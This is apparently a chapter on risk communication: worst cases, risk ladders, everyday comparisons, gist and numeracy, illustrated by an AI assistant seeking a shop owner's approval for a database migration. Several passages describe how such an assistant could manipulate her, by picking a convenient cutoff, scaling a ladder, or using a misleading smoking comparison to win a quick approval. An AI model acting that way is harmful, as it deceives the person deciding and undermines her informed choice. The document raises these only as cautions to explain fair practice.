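The committee's other concern was that the government mostly assessed risks one at a time. Professor Jim Hall, who studies infrastructure, told the committee that about 15% of homes in the country are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. A planner who counted only the homes that could flood would miss most of the people a flood could affect.

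The shop also faces a linked risk. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 migrations under plan A damage the records, and 10% of untested backups don't work. Assessed separately, neither problem would close the business, because a working backup can restore damaged records and a faulty backup does no harm until someone needs it. Both together would close it, because the records would be lost for good. If the two failures are independent, this happens in 100 × 0.1 = 10 of every 10,000 migrations. But if the records and the backup are on the same disk, one fault can ruin both, and the figure could approach 100 in 10,000. The assistant has to check for such shared causes before it relies on the lower figure.

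The UK government agreed with the spirit of the committee's report and accepted many of its recommendations. The 2026 register's eight linked scenarios are a further step. The problem is hard, and one witness had told the committee that no country had solved it. In *Are we ready?* (2026), a new House of Lords committee still found that most resilience plans covered single emergencies rather than several that happen together or trigger each other.

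Two witnesses, Sir David Spiegelhalter and Dr Alexandra Freeman, pointed out that very different disasters often have similar effects, so it might make sense to start with the effects and work backwards. The owner doesn't need separate warnings about faulty disks, mistyped commands and power cuts if all three destroy her records. She would learn more from a single warning about lost records that gives the combined probability.

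The German risk researcher Ortwin Renn proposed replacing the two scores with nine indicators. They include whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear. Both matter to the owner, but a plain sentence on each would serve her better than nine ratings for every outcome.

### How bad is "reasonable"?

The Lords committee called the choice of a reasonable worst case a "subjective judgement" with a high level of uncertainty. The government discounts "highly unlikely" variations but doesn't put a number on that phrase. It seems to mean variations that would be unusual even if the hazard occurred. It probably can't refer to the overall likelihood, because the register includes scenarios with a chance below 0.2%.

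The owner's figures show how much can depend on that judgement. Under plan A, 800 of 10,000 migrations go wrong in some way, and 10 of those 800 (1 in 80) end in permanent loss. Under plan B, 400 go wrong and 1 of those ends in permanent loss. The table shows the same figures with three possible cutoffs applied.

| The assistant leaves out an outcome if it makes up | Worst case for plan A | Worst case for plan B |
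|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 50 failures | Long outage, £60,000 | Long outage, £60,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 failures | Permanent loss, £2 million | Long outage, £60,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures | Permanent loss, £2 million | Permanent loss, £2 million |

All three cutoffs sound reasonable. The first hides the danger completely, and the second wrongly suggests that the backup test removes it. An assistant could steer the answer by choosing the cutoff.

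The government can fairly reply that a fixed cutoff would need a probability for every form of every hazard, and often nobody has one. Expert judgement can draw on evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, and outside challenge makes it harder for a department to choose a convenient scenario. But usually no outsider challenges the assistant's choice of scenario, so the assistant should at least use the same outcomes for every plan and include any outcome that would close the business, however small its share of the failures.

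### Adding the most likely case

A worst case on its own also leaves out what will probably happen. Surgeons at the University of Wisconsin developed an aid called Best Case/Worst Case for a similar problem, helping frail patients decide about major surgery. The surgeon draws a vertical bar for each option, with the best case at the top, the worst at the bottom and the most likely marked in between, then describes what the patient's life would be like in each case instead of giving percentages.

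The most likely case helps keep the patient from mistaking the worst case for a forecast. It also shows whether an option usually turns out closer to its best or worst case, which a government scenario doesn't. Patients can also compare whole futures that would be hard to reduce to one number, such as a long stay in a nursing home and a shorter life at home.

The aid works less well for a tail risk. For the migration, both plans have the same best and most likely case (no problems) and the same worst case (permanent loss). The only visible difference would be the £4,000 for the test, so plan B would look like a waste of money. The diagram also gives the worst case as much space as the most likely case, which is 920 times as likely under plan A. An assistant could use the three cases but would have to write the counts beside them.

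### What an AI assistant can borrow

Government planners can't choose whether to face a pandemic, so they use a worst case to decide how much harm to prepare for, and one well-chosen scenario can be enough for that. The shop owner needs more than one scenario because she is deciding whether to go ahead with the migration at all.

The assistant can still copy much of the method by writing a concrete scenario before estimating its likelihood, and by giving the estimate for a stated period. It can also ask a database specialist, or at least a separate AI system, to look for worse outcomes it has missed, since it is judging its own plan.

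The assistant should improve on the government's method in one respect. Taken literally, the chance of a pandemic that kills exactly 840,000 people is close to zero, so the official likelihood must cover events of roughly that size. Counting everything at least as bad avoids this vagueness:

"Of every 10,000 migrations like this one, 800 cost the shop £3,000 or more if we migrate now. Of those, 100 cost £60,000 or more, and 10 destroy all the records and close the business. If we test the backup first, which costs £4,000, the figures are 400, 20 and 1."

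The words "or more" mean that the likelihood includes worse outcomes, even when the assistant doesn't describe them. If the message stopped at "£60,000 or more", the owner would know that the figure could be higher, but not that the business could close. With the government's usual format of one scenario and one likelihood, she might not learn either.

Some outcomes will be worse than anything in the assistant's data. A faulty migration might, for example, publish the customers' details as well as destroy the records, and the owner could then face legal claims after losing her business. If the assistant can't estimate how likely this is, it can write:

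"The worst outcome in these figures is the permanent loss of all records. The migration could also expose your customers' details, which might lead to legal claims. I have no reliable estimate of that risk, and the figures don't include it."

A general warning that "worse outcomes are possible" is true of every plan, so it wouldn't help her choose between them. The assistant should name a worse outcome if knowing about it could change her decision or if she could act to prevent it. Here, she could ask the assistant to remove old customer details before the move.

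## Risk ladders and comparisons with everyday risks

Even when the list of outcomes is complete, the owner may not know whether 10 in 10,000 is a lot, because she has no similar figures to compare it with. The assistant could place the risk on a scale with others, or compare it with a familiar risk such as driving. Both methods can help her understand the size of the risk, but they also let the assistant influence how large it feels to her.

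### The case for comparisons

In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical plant managers. One of its chapters, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, points out that most people know how long three feet is but not how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. Larger probabilities can also be hard to judge without a comparison. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients often regard a 20% risk of breaking a bone as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high.

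People can barely tell very small probabilities apart without context. In the experiment on radon and nuclear waste described in the section on dread, some homeowners learned only that the radiation in their home was 200 times lower than the normal outdoor level. They felt less threatened than people who read that their cancer risk was 1 in 100,000, or even 1 in 1,000,000. But this kind of comparison can falsely reassure people, because it leaves out how dangerous the normal level is.

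Comparisons can also correct some large errors. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), people who saw the likelihoods of other hazards tended to make fewer gross overestimates of rare events. Their answers still depended heavily on whether they had to use the format "1 in x" or "x in 100,000".

### Building a risk ladder

A risk ladder shows a risk on a scale with other risks, usually with the smallest at the bottom. The writer has to decide which risks to include, where the scale starts and stops, and whether it is linear or logarithmic. The writer may also mark an action level, above which people should act, and put advice beside each rung.

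The radon and nuclear waste experiment included a typical ladder. It ran from 0 to 10 picocuries of radiation per litre of air and gave the cancer risk at 11 levels. It also marked 4 picocuries, the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends action, and showed the risks of dying from stroke, diabetes and bowel cancer. A red arrow pointed to the reader's own level.

Each rung of a risk ladder depends on assumptions about the people it describes. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative's *Radon Risk Chart–A*, a classroom handout, assumes that people spend about 18 hours a day at home, so someone who is home for only 9 hours has to halve the risk. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* shows a ladder that translates radon levels into cigarettes per day, and warns that smokers and non-smokers may understand the comparison differently. Familiar comparisons still seem to help.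 Keller (2011), in *Using a Familiar Risk Comparison Within a Risk Ladder*, cites earlier experiments in which they were especially useful to people who struggle with numbers.

An action level is harder to justify for the shop than for radon. An official agency can recommend one threshold for millions of homes, but the right threshold for the owner depends on her savings and how much she would mind losing the business. If the assistant wrote "test the backup above 5 in 10,000", it would be choosing the threshold for her. It could reasonably quote a threshold from her insurer or supplier if it named the source.

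### How position changes the perceived threat

In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) tested whether a risk feels larger when it sits higher on the ladder. In two experiments, New Jersey homeowners imagined a particular level of radon or asbestos in their homes and read a brochure about the risk. The same level appeared either a quarter or three-quarters of the way up the ladder.

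Position on the ladder significantly affected how threatened people felt in both experiments and, in one, how willing they were to reduce the contamination. The researchers later estimated that this change in position had about the same effect on perceived threat as doubling the actual risk. Changing the units from 15 fibres per litre to 450 fibres per cubic foot, roughly the same concentration, had no effect.

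The assistant could produce the same shift for the shop owner just by choosing where the ladder starts and stops:

| Scale of the ladder | Plan A (10 in 10,000) | Plan B (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from 0 to 10 in 10,000 | At the top | 10% of the way up |
| Linear, from 0 to 40 in 10,000 | 25% of the way up | 2.5% of the way up |
| Logarithmic, from 1 in 10,000 to certainty | 25% of the way up | At the bottom |
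| Logarithmic, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 75% of the way up | 50% of the way up |

All four ladders are accurate. The last one puts plan A in the position where the homeowners found a risk more threatening, but anyone who reads the scale as linear will also think plan B is two-thirds as risky as plan A.

The other risks on a ladder may not be enough to correct this impression. Hess, Visschers and colleagues tracked the gaze of 47 people in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?* (2011) and found that they looked mainly at the risk in question and less at the others.

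A ladder can still bring people's reactions more in line with the size of the risk. In the radon and nuclear waste experiment, adding the chart made people feel more threatened by a 40 in 1,000 risk from radon and less threatened by a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste. But the chart combined a ladder, comparisons and an action level, so the experiment can't show which helped. The chart also placed the large risk near the top and the small one at the bottom, which would have pushed reactions in the same directions.

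A ladder adds little to the counts for the owner's two plans. It might be more useful if she had to rank a dozen different risks to her records, as long as the assistant used the same scale every time.

### Micromorts

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. To convert a probability of death into micromorts, multiply it by a million. The seat-belt researchers' estimate of one fatal accident in 3.5 million car trips becomes:

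1 ÷ 3,500,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.29 micromorts per trip

The micromort replaces awkward fractions with manageable numbers and makes it easier to compare activities of different lengths. For example, a table in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) gives 88,000 deaths per million people from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years. That is 88,000 micromorts over 7,300 days, or about 12 a day. On these old figures, a day of smoking carries about the same risk of death as 42 car trips. The daily figure is only an average, because the harm from smoking builds up over time.

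A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the unit doesn't apply to Plan A's 1,000-in-a-million chance of permanent loss. The assistant could invent a similar unit for lost records, but the owner would then have to learn a new word for a risk that can be written as "10 in 10,000".

### What can go wrong with everyday comparisons

The manual's best-known warning concerns a plant manager who tells a public meeting that the factory's emissions are less dangerous than driving there or smoking a cigarette during the break. The audience will probably also hear that they must accept the emissions because the risk is smaller, and that anyone who drives or smokes has no right to object. Neither claim follows, because people choose to drive and have some control over it, while the factory imposes its emissions on them. They also benefit from driving but may get nothing from the factory.

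The owner is in a different position because she can refuse the migration, and her shop gets the benefits. But her staff and customers can't refuse it. She could also fairly object to "you take bigger risks every day", since taking one risk doesn't commit her to taking another.

Slovic and colleagues tested how much such comparisons influence people. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in an imaginary trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All read that attending the school for three years added 0.23 deaths per million students. Some also saw a statement from the company's expert and a table that listed smoking, diet drinks, chest X-rays, peanut butter and living in a brick house as more dangerous. Others saw this material followed by a critique from an opposing expert, who argued that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable.

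| What the jurors saw | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the critique | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem much smaller, and the critique completely reversed the effect. The largest group had only 60 people, and the trial was artificial. *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the experiment and found both effects again, but they were much weaker. People's backgrounds and general beliefs about risk mattered more. Participants also seemed less likely to change their minds after the critique if the company's expert had dismissed the objections in advance. An assistant could misuse this by answering the owner's doubts before she has thought of them.

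The table in the asbestos trial had another fault. It made eating peanut butter look about 48 times as dangerous as attending the school (11 deaths per million against 0.23), but the peanut butter figure was for eating four tablespoons a day, presumably for a lifetime, while the school figure was for three years. Assuming a 70-year life, the risk per year is about 0.16 deaths per million for peanut butter and about 0.08 for the school, which makes peanut butter only about twice as dangerous.

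The harms in that table were all deaths, but comparing a lost database with a car crash also requires the owner to decide how many lost businesses are as bad as one death. A single number hides that judgment. Even a purely financial comparison can fail, because a £2 million loss is far more serious for a family shop than for a supermarket chain.

Finally, the writer chooses the comparisons. Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, suggests checking whether any of the comparison risks are smaller than the one under discussion. In the asbestos table, none were smaller, as one would expect from a company trying to make its risk look small.

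### The acceptability ranking and its test

The manual sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how acceptable a factory's neighbours are likely to find them. The ranking is based on experience, not on an experiment.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two different times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of the same risk |
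| 2 | Doing something and not doing it; alternative solutions to a problem; the same risk in other places |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all sources of that harm |
| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; risks to workers and to residents; other risks from the same source; other specific causes of the same illness or injury |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks, such as factory emissions and driving |

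In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to rate the manual's own example of each kind of comparison. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and people rated even the comparison of unrelated risks fairly favourably.

Slovic and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the manual, suggested reasons for caution. Participants had imagined advising a plant manager who was about to speak to a concerned community in a calm setting, and an angry community might react differently. The example comparing unrelated risks also included a statement that it was meant only to give a sense of scale, which many real comparisons leave out.

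Later studies did not support the ranking either. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, surveyed more than 200 New Jersey residents and found no correlation between the ranking and their judgments, in either a calm scenario or one with open conflict. Residents also ranked the comparisons so differently from one another that no single order could suit them all. Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to some comparisons. The addition did not lower people's ratings of the comparisons, and people were equally likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them with or without it. But seeing the comparisons did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the factory's risk.

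These results are good evidence against using the ranking to predict what people will object to. They don't show that comparisons of unrelated risks are fair, because people can like a comparison that misleads them. The ranking also doesn't fit the shop owner's question. Comparisons between alternatives rank second and comparisons with cost rank fourth, but she needs both to choose between the plans.

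### A fair comparison and an unfair one

To build a fair comparison, the assistant needs two more figures, both invented here. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 similar shops lose all their records if they stay on the old database for the length of the move and the 60 days after it. Suppose also that 100 in 10,000 would lose everything if they migrated without any backup. The assistant could write:

"Of every 10,000 shops like yours that migrate now, 10 permanently lose all their records during the move or in the 60 days after it. If they test the backup first, which costs £4,000, 1 loses its records. Of every 10,000 that stay on the old database for the same period, 2 lose their records. If 10,000 migrated with no backup, 100 would lose theirs."

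An assistant that wanted a quick approval could use the smoking figure:

"The chance of losing your records is only 0.1%. Smoking a pack a day for 20 years is 88 times as likely to kill you, and plenty of people do that."

The arithmetic is correct, since 88,000 in a million is 88 times 1,000 in a million. An assistant could just as accurately push her to refuse by writing that the migration is 3,500 times as likely to destroy her records as a car trip is to kill her. The two comparisons make the same risk look trivial or terrifying, and neither helps her choose a plan.

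In the fair version, every figure describes the same harm, over the same period, in the same kind of shop. The smoking sentence compares lost records with deaths, one job with 20 years, and shops with smokers. It also gives only one comparison, chosen because it is larger. The fair version includes figures above and below plan A's 10 in 10,000. Most importantly, the smoking sentence leaves out plan B. The manual warns against omitting alternatives safer than the one the writer recommends.

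In every request, the assistant should compare risks that involve the same kind of harm, period and population, give more than one comparison, and include the alternative plan. Applying these rules still takes judgement. The figure of 100 in 10,000 shows what the backup already achieves, but as the only comparison it would be a decoy that made plan A look safe. A matching period can also mislead if it is too short. If the owner would otherwise keep the old database for years, its risk of 2 in 10,000 per 60 days adds up to about 12 in 10,000 per year, so she needs the yearly risk for both the old and the new database.

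The assistant proposed the migration, so it should also explain where the comparison figures came from and offer any competing estimate, such as the supplier's. If it has no reliable figures for other shops, it should compare only the two plans and not substitute the risks of smoking or driving.

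## Gist and verbatim understanding of risk

Comparisons with other risks may help the shop owner conclude that a 10 in 10,000 chance of permanent loss is "small, but it could finish me". That conclusion is a gist, the simple meaning a person takes from information. The exact number is verbatim information. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people remember both but usually decide by the gist. *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health* (Reyna, 2008) applies this idea to surgery, genetic risk and cancer prevention. If the theory is right, an assistant can state every probability correctly and still leave the owner with a gist that leads her to a plan she wouldn't want.

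### Two separate memories

Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues that people store exact information and its gist at the same time and independently of each other, rather than first taking in a number and then working out what it means.

Much of the evidence comes from memory for sentences. People who read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may later believe they also read "The bird is under the table", because it fits the gist. In tests soon after reading, memory for the gist was not correlated with memory for the exact words, as it should have been if people had worked out the gist from the words they remembered. A week later, people seemed to use the gist to recognise both the real sentences and the invented ones.

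Remembering exact numbers can even make reasoning worse. In some problems where the numbers suggested the wrong answer and the gist supported the right one, people reasoned better once the numbers were gone and their memory of them had begun to fade. This doesn't justify hiding the assistant's figures, because forgetting them helps only people whose gist is correct.

People can also know the number without understanding the gist. Reyna gives the example of patients who have just learned that they have a rare disease and fall back on the exact words because they don't yet understand them. The owner could repeat "10 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000" to her accountant without knowing whether the difference is worth £4,000.

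The same number means different things in different settings, so no table can translate numbers into gists. A 20% chance is low for rain but high for a heart attack. The gist also depends on the reader's values, mood and view of the world, according to *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening leaflet*.

### Some or none, more or less, how much

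Gists vary in precision. The simplest is categorical and separates something from nothing, as in "some money" and "no money". An ordinal gist separates more from less. Exact amounts are more precise than either. According to the theory, adults start with the simplest level and move to a more precise one only if the simpler one doesn't separate the options.

| Level | What the owner compares | Where it leaves her |
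|---|---|---|
| Some or none | Both plans could lose everything, but only plan B has an extra cost | Plan A looks better |
| More or less | Plan B makes ruin less likely but costs more | She has to weigh ruin against money |
| Exact amounts | 10 in 10,000 at no extra cost, or 1 in 10,000 for £4,000 | She can judge whether the reduction is worth the price |

The first row shows why "both plans could lose everything" is a poor summary. It is true, but it makes the plans look equally dangerous, leaving the £4,000 cost of one plan as the only difference. Taken literally, the theory suggests that the owner could stop there and choose plan A. "Testing first makes ruin ten times less likely" lets her weigh the reduction in danger against the cost.

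The Allais paradox is a similar puzzle about choice. In the first problem, people can take $1 million for certain or accept a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. The second problem replaces an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. That leaves an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people now prefer the $5 million gamble. Under standard theory, making the same change to both options shouldn't reverse anyone's preference.

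*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* attributes the reversal to the categories of outcome in each option. In the first problem, only the gamble can leave a person with nothing. In the second, both options can, so people compare the size of the prizes instead. Plans A and B resemble the second problem because ruin is possible under both. The false claim that the test "removes the danger" would make them seem more like the first.

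### How the theory explains framing

The theory's best-known application is to the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One group chooses between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group chooses between a programme under which "400 people will die" and a gamble with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. All four options save 200 people on average, but most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

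Fuzzy-trace theory explains this in four steps:

1. In the "saved" version, people reduce the sure option to "some people live" and the gamble to "some people live or nobody lives".
2. "Some people live" appears in both options, so the contrast that remains is between some and none.
3. People value saving some lives over saving none, so they take the sure option.
4. In the "die" version, the gists are "some people die" and "some people die or nobody dies". People prefer that nobody dies, so they take the gamble.

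Prospect theory explains the same choices by the size of the numbers. Each extra life saved counts for a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each extra death also counts for a little less, so the gamble seems better than 400 certain deaths. The "zero" part of the gamble adds nothing to this calculation, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero, whereas in fuzzy-trace theory that part causes the whole effect.

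Researchers can therefore compare the theories by deleting parts of the gamble, an approach that goes back to *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice* (Reyna and Brainerd, 1991). *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a recent large test in which 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each person saw the same type of description in all four. The table shows how often they chose the gamble.

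| What people read | Gain version | Loss version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| Gamble without its zero part | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Gamble with only its zero part | 11% | 82% | 71 points |
| Both options described completely | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

The usual framing effect disappeared without the zero part of the gamble ("a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved", or "a 1/3 chance that nobody dies") and became about three times as large when only the zero part was given. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts both results.

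### Rival explanations

Prospect theory doesn't predict this pattern, but the results don't refute the theory outright. As DeKay points out, it doesn't specify what people infer from a gamble with half its outcomes missing.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out another gap in the usual wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers everyone. Some readers may take the sentence to mean "at least 200", which makes the sure option better than the gamble. If they read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure option becomes worse. This ambiguity could produce the framing effect without any gists of "some" and "none". In some experiments, however, researchers first trained people to fill in the missing outcomes. DeKay concludes from the evidence overall that the ambiguity can cause framing effects but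 doesn't seem to be necessary for them.

Another explanation is that people simply prefer an option described in purely good terms to one described in mixed terms, and a mixed one to a purely bad one. This explanation makes many of the same predictions as fuzzy-trace theory, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the deletion experiments.

The last row of the table is a problem for both accounts. When people read about everyone who lives and everyone who dies under both options, the categorical contrasts should cancel out and the framing effect should vanish, but a difference of 10 points remained. In the model that best explained this difference, "400 people will not be saved" is less extreme than "no people will be saved". DeKay added that model after planning the study, although it also fitted data from an earlier experiment. He suggests that theories of this kind should rely less on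 sharp categories and more on degrees of good and bad.

Poor number skills are a weaker explanation for framing effects. According to *A new intuitionism*, these effects grow when researchers delete the numbers, even though removing them should help people who struggle with arithmetic. Reyna and Brainerd (2011), in *Dual Processes in Decision Making and Developmental Neuroscience*, report that some biases emerge as children grow up, while their number skills are improving. Number skills may still affect how easily someone gets the correct gist from a table of figures.

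Whichever theory is right, complete descriptions cut the framing effect by more than half, which is another reason to give both frames for each plan.

### Right number, wrong gist

The owner could read both counts correctly and still conclude "neither of these will happen", and so see no reason to pay for the test. Or, if 10 in 10,000 seems like a real danger to her and 1 in 10,000 seems practically zero, she could conclude "plan A can ruin me and plan B can't". She would then pay for the test in the mistaken belief that it eliminates the risk. An accurate gist would be "ruin is possible but improbable under both plans, and much less likely if we test".

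An assistant that supplies the gist can make the decision for her. "The extra risk is negligible" and "The test is well worth the money" both fit the same figures, but each summary contains a judgement about how much £4,000 matters compared with the business.

Medicine leaflets raise the same difficulty. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information* describes an Australian leaflet that gave the chance of avoiding each side effect, to show readers that most people will not have it. It did this partly because readers often overestimate these risks. "Most people avoid it" is a fair correction for a reader who expects to fall ill, but it is also true of a drug that harms 40 people in 100.

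### Tests in medicine

*The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* reports the largest relevant trial, which tested a short leaflet about bowel cancer screening. The leaflet put verbal labels beside its numbers, such as "most people" beside 98 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned 4,452 British adults aged 45 to 59 to receive the standard booklet with or without the leaflet. Among those who replied, 95% of the leaflet group had adequate knowledge, compared with 91% of those who received only the booklet.

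That is a small gain, and only 22% of the people in the trial returned the questionnaire. The leaflet also didn't help people with poor number skills more than others, although it was written partly to reduce such inequalities. About 98% of respondents intended to have the test, so the leaflet had almost no room to change their intentions.

The same article cites two randomised trials in which gist-based programmes improved understanding and had lasting effects on health outcomes. One tested a sex-education course for 734 adolescents, and the other tested an online tutor about the genetic risk of breast cancer. Both programmes gave people far more teaching than a shop owner would get from a request for approval.

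Explaining the gist may also make pictures more persuasive. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites a study in which icon arrays increased patients' willingness to take a new medicine most when paired with an explanation of what the risks and benefits meant. The effect was clearest among patients with low numeracy, though greater willingness doesn't prove better understanding.

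### When the data contradict what people believe

A reader's prior beliefs may also affect the gist she takes from the figures. Tubau, Colomé and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2023) examined this in three experiments with 343, 265 and 191 students, reported in *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*.

Some students read a problem in which 50 of 100 people caught a cold. Of those 50, 15 had slept with the window open, as had 5 of the 50 who stayed well. A person who slept with the window open therefore had a 75% chance (15 in 20) of catching a cold. Other students read the same numbers about people who ate oranges every day, which made oranges look like a cause of colds. Each student also solved a problem whose correct answer was 25%.

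Icon arrays helped considerably. In the first experiment, 48% of numerical answers were exactly right with icons and 9% with text. Even with icons, beliefs weakened the effect of the data, though they didn't override it. The two true answers were 50 points apart, and students who saw icons put them 39 points apart when the data were believable and 23 points apart when they weren't.

In the third experiment, the students had to answer with two counts ("how many people, out of how many?"), and believability no longer significantly affected their numerical answers. This may be because they went back to the exact figures to answer the question. The students had no stake in the answer, whereas the owner may have trusted her backup for years. If she assumes that backups always work, a clear count may not be enough. The assistant should address the belief directly: "You have a backup, but nobody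 has ever tried to restore the shop from it."

### Is anyone measuring gist?

In the framing experiments, researchers infer the gist only from the choice it is meant to explain. The theory also leaves some comparisons open, such as whether "400 people will not be saved" is better than "nobody will be saved", so DeKay had to test three versions of the theory.

*A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, a study of flu vaccination, asked people directly whether the risks of the vaccine were, overall and for them, none, low, medium or high. The paper anticipates that other theorists will call such questions vague, but defends them on the grounds that people make decisions with crude categories. But an owner who answers "low" could mean that the loss is improbable or that she could live with it. The second meaning is already close to a decision, so it would not be surprising if her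 answer predicted her choice.

People can also get the gist right by mistake. In a problem where the true figure was 25%, Tubau and colleagues counted any answer below 40% as being in the right direction. In one group, 52 of 67 answers met this standard, but 25 of those 52 were numbers that common errors would produce, such as calculating 5 out of 50 and answering 10%. Similarly, if the owner says "plan B is safer", she may have understood the figures or just assumed that the expensive option is better.

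### Writing a gist the owner can check

The theory and these experiments suggest a method for the assistant, although it is an inference from them and not a tested procedure.

The communicator should write the intended gist in a sentence that shows how the plans differ, such as "The chance of losing everything is small either way, and much smaller if we test first."

**The assistant should check that the numbers support the gist.** A fall from 10 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 justifies calling the risk "much smaller", but not saying "testing makes the migration safe", because one shop in 10,000 still loses everything and others have outages. The assistant should also check whether the sentence would still be true if the two plans were swapped. "Both plans carry some risk" would be, so it can't help her choose.

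Whether the lower risk is worth £4,000 depends on how much the owner values protecting the business compared with keeping the money, so the assistant should mention both.

**Show the gist and the numbers together.** The bowel cancer leaflet came with the full booklet, so readers could check the short version against the long one. In a request for approval, a few lines are enough:

"If we migrate now, 10 of every 10,000 migrations like this one permanently destroy all the shop's records, and 9,990 keep them. If we test the backup first, 1 destroys them and 9,999 keep them. So the chance of losing everything is small either way, and the £4,000 test cuts it to a tenth. Testing is the better choice if protecting the business from ruin matters most to you, and migrating now is better if you would rather keep the £4,000 and accept the larger chance."

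If she then asks which plan the assistant recommends, it can answer, as long as it says which of those two values it has put first.

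## Numeracy and the choice of format for a particular person

A message whose gist is obvious to one shop owner may confuse another, because people differ greatly in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) uses the narrower term statistical numeracy for skills such as comparing probabilities and converting them between forms. These skills contribute to risk literacy, the ability to interpret risk information accurately and act on it.

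Numeracy and education often go together, but people can have one without the other. According to *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, an OECD report on its international survey of adults' skills, many adults with similar schooling have markedly different skills, and some people with few qualifications have strong skills that they learned at work. The owner has never studied statistics, but she may have become very good with percentages by pricing stock for 20 years.

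Numeracy also differs from intelligence. Cokely and colleagues tested 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, and found a correlation of about 0.5 between numeracy and scores on an intelligence test (1 would be a perfect correlation). After they allowed for intelligence, numeracy still helped predict who understood claims about toothpaste, cancer screening and weather forecasts. Numeracy also differs from confidence with numbers, which is a person's own opinion of her ability and may be wrong.

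### Measuring numeracy

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues published a three-question numeracy test in 1997, and Lipkus and colleagues extended it to 11 questions in 2001. One question asks which is the biggest risk: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* notes that researchers sometimes use this question alone as a basic measure of numeracy. About 20% of the well-educated Americans in Lipkus's studies failed questions about the size of risks. But the biggest-risk question uses the awkward 1-in-X format, and some of the people who get it wrong could probably answer correctly if the same risks were written as 10, 1 and 100 in 1,000.

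The Lipkus test is too easy to separate people with good number skills. The average score in the Berlin sample was 9.7 out of 11. Cokely and colleagues therefore developed the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. In one, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. What is the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red? Counting makes this easier:

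- Of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of those are poisonous.
- The other 80 include another 4 poisonous ones.
- So 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, or 50%.

This is the same kind of problem as working out what a flag from the migration check means. The test is too hard for many people, and 49% of a large American web panel scored in the lowest of its four bands. Researchers who study the general public often add the three Schwartz questions. The combined test spreads scores better and still takes less than four minutes.

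A third approach is the subjective numeracy scale, on which people rate their own ability. The ratings correlate with scores on the Lipkus test, and rating yourself probably feels less like an exam.

### How numerate are adults?

The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the latest international figures. The survey covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The table shows the average for OECD members.

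| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What people at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 9% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 16% | Use decimals and common fractions and percentages in one or two steps |
| 2 | 31% | Carry out several steps and evaluate simple claims |
| 3 | 31% | Combine several sources of data or meet several conditions |
| 4 | 12% | Solve multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
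| 5 | 2% | Understand statistical concepts and judge whether data support a claim |

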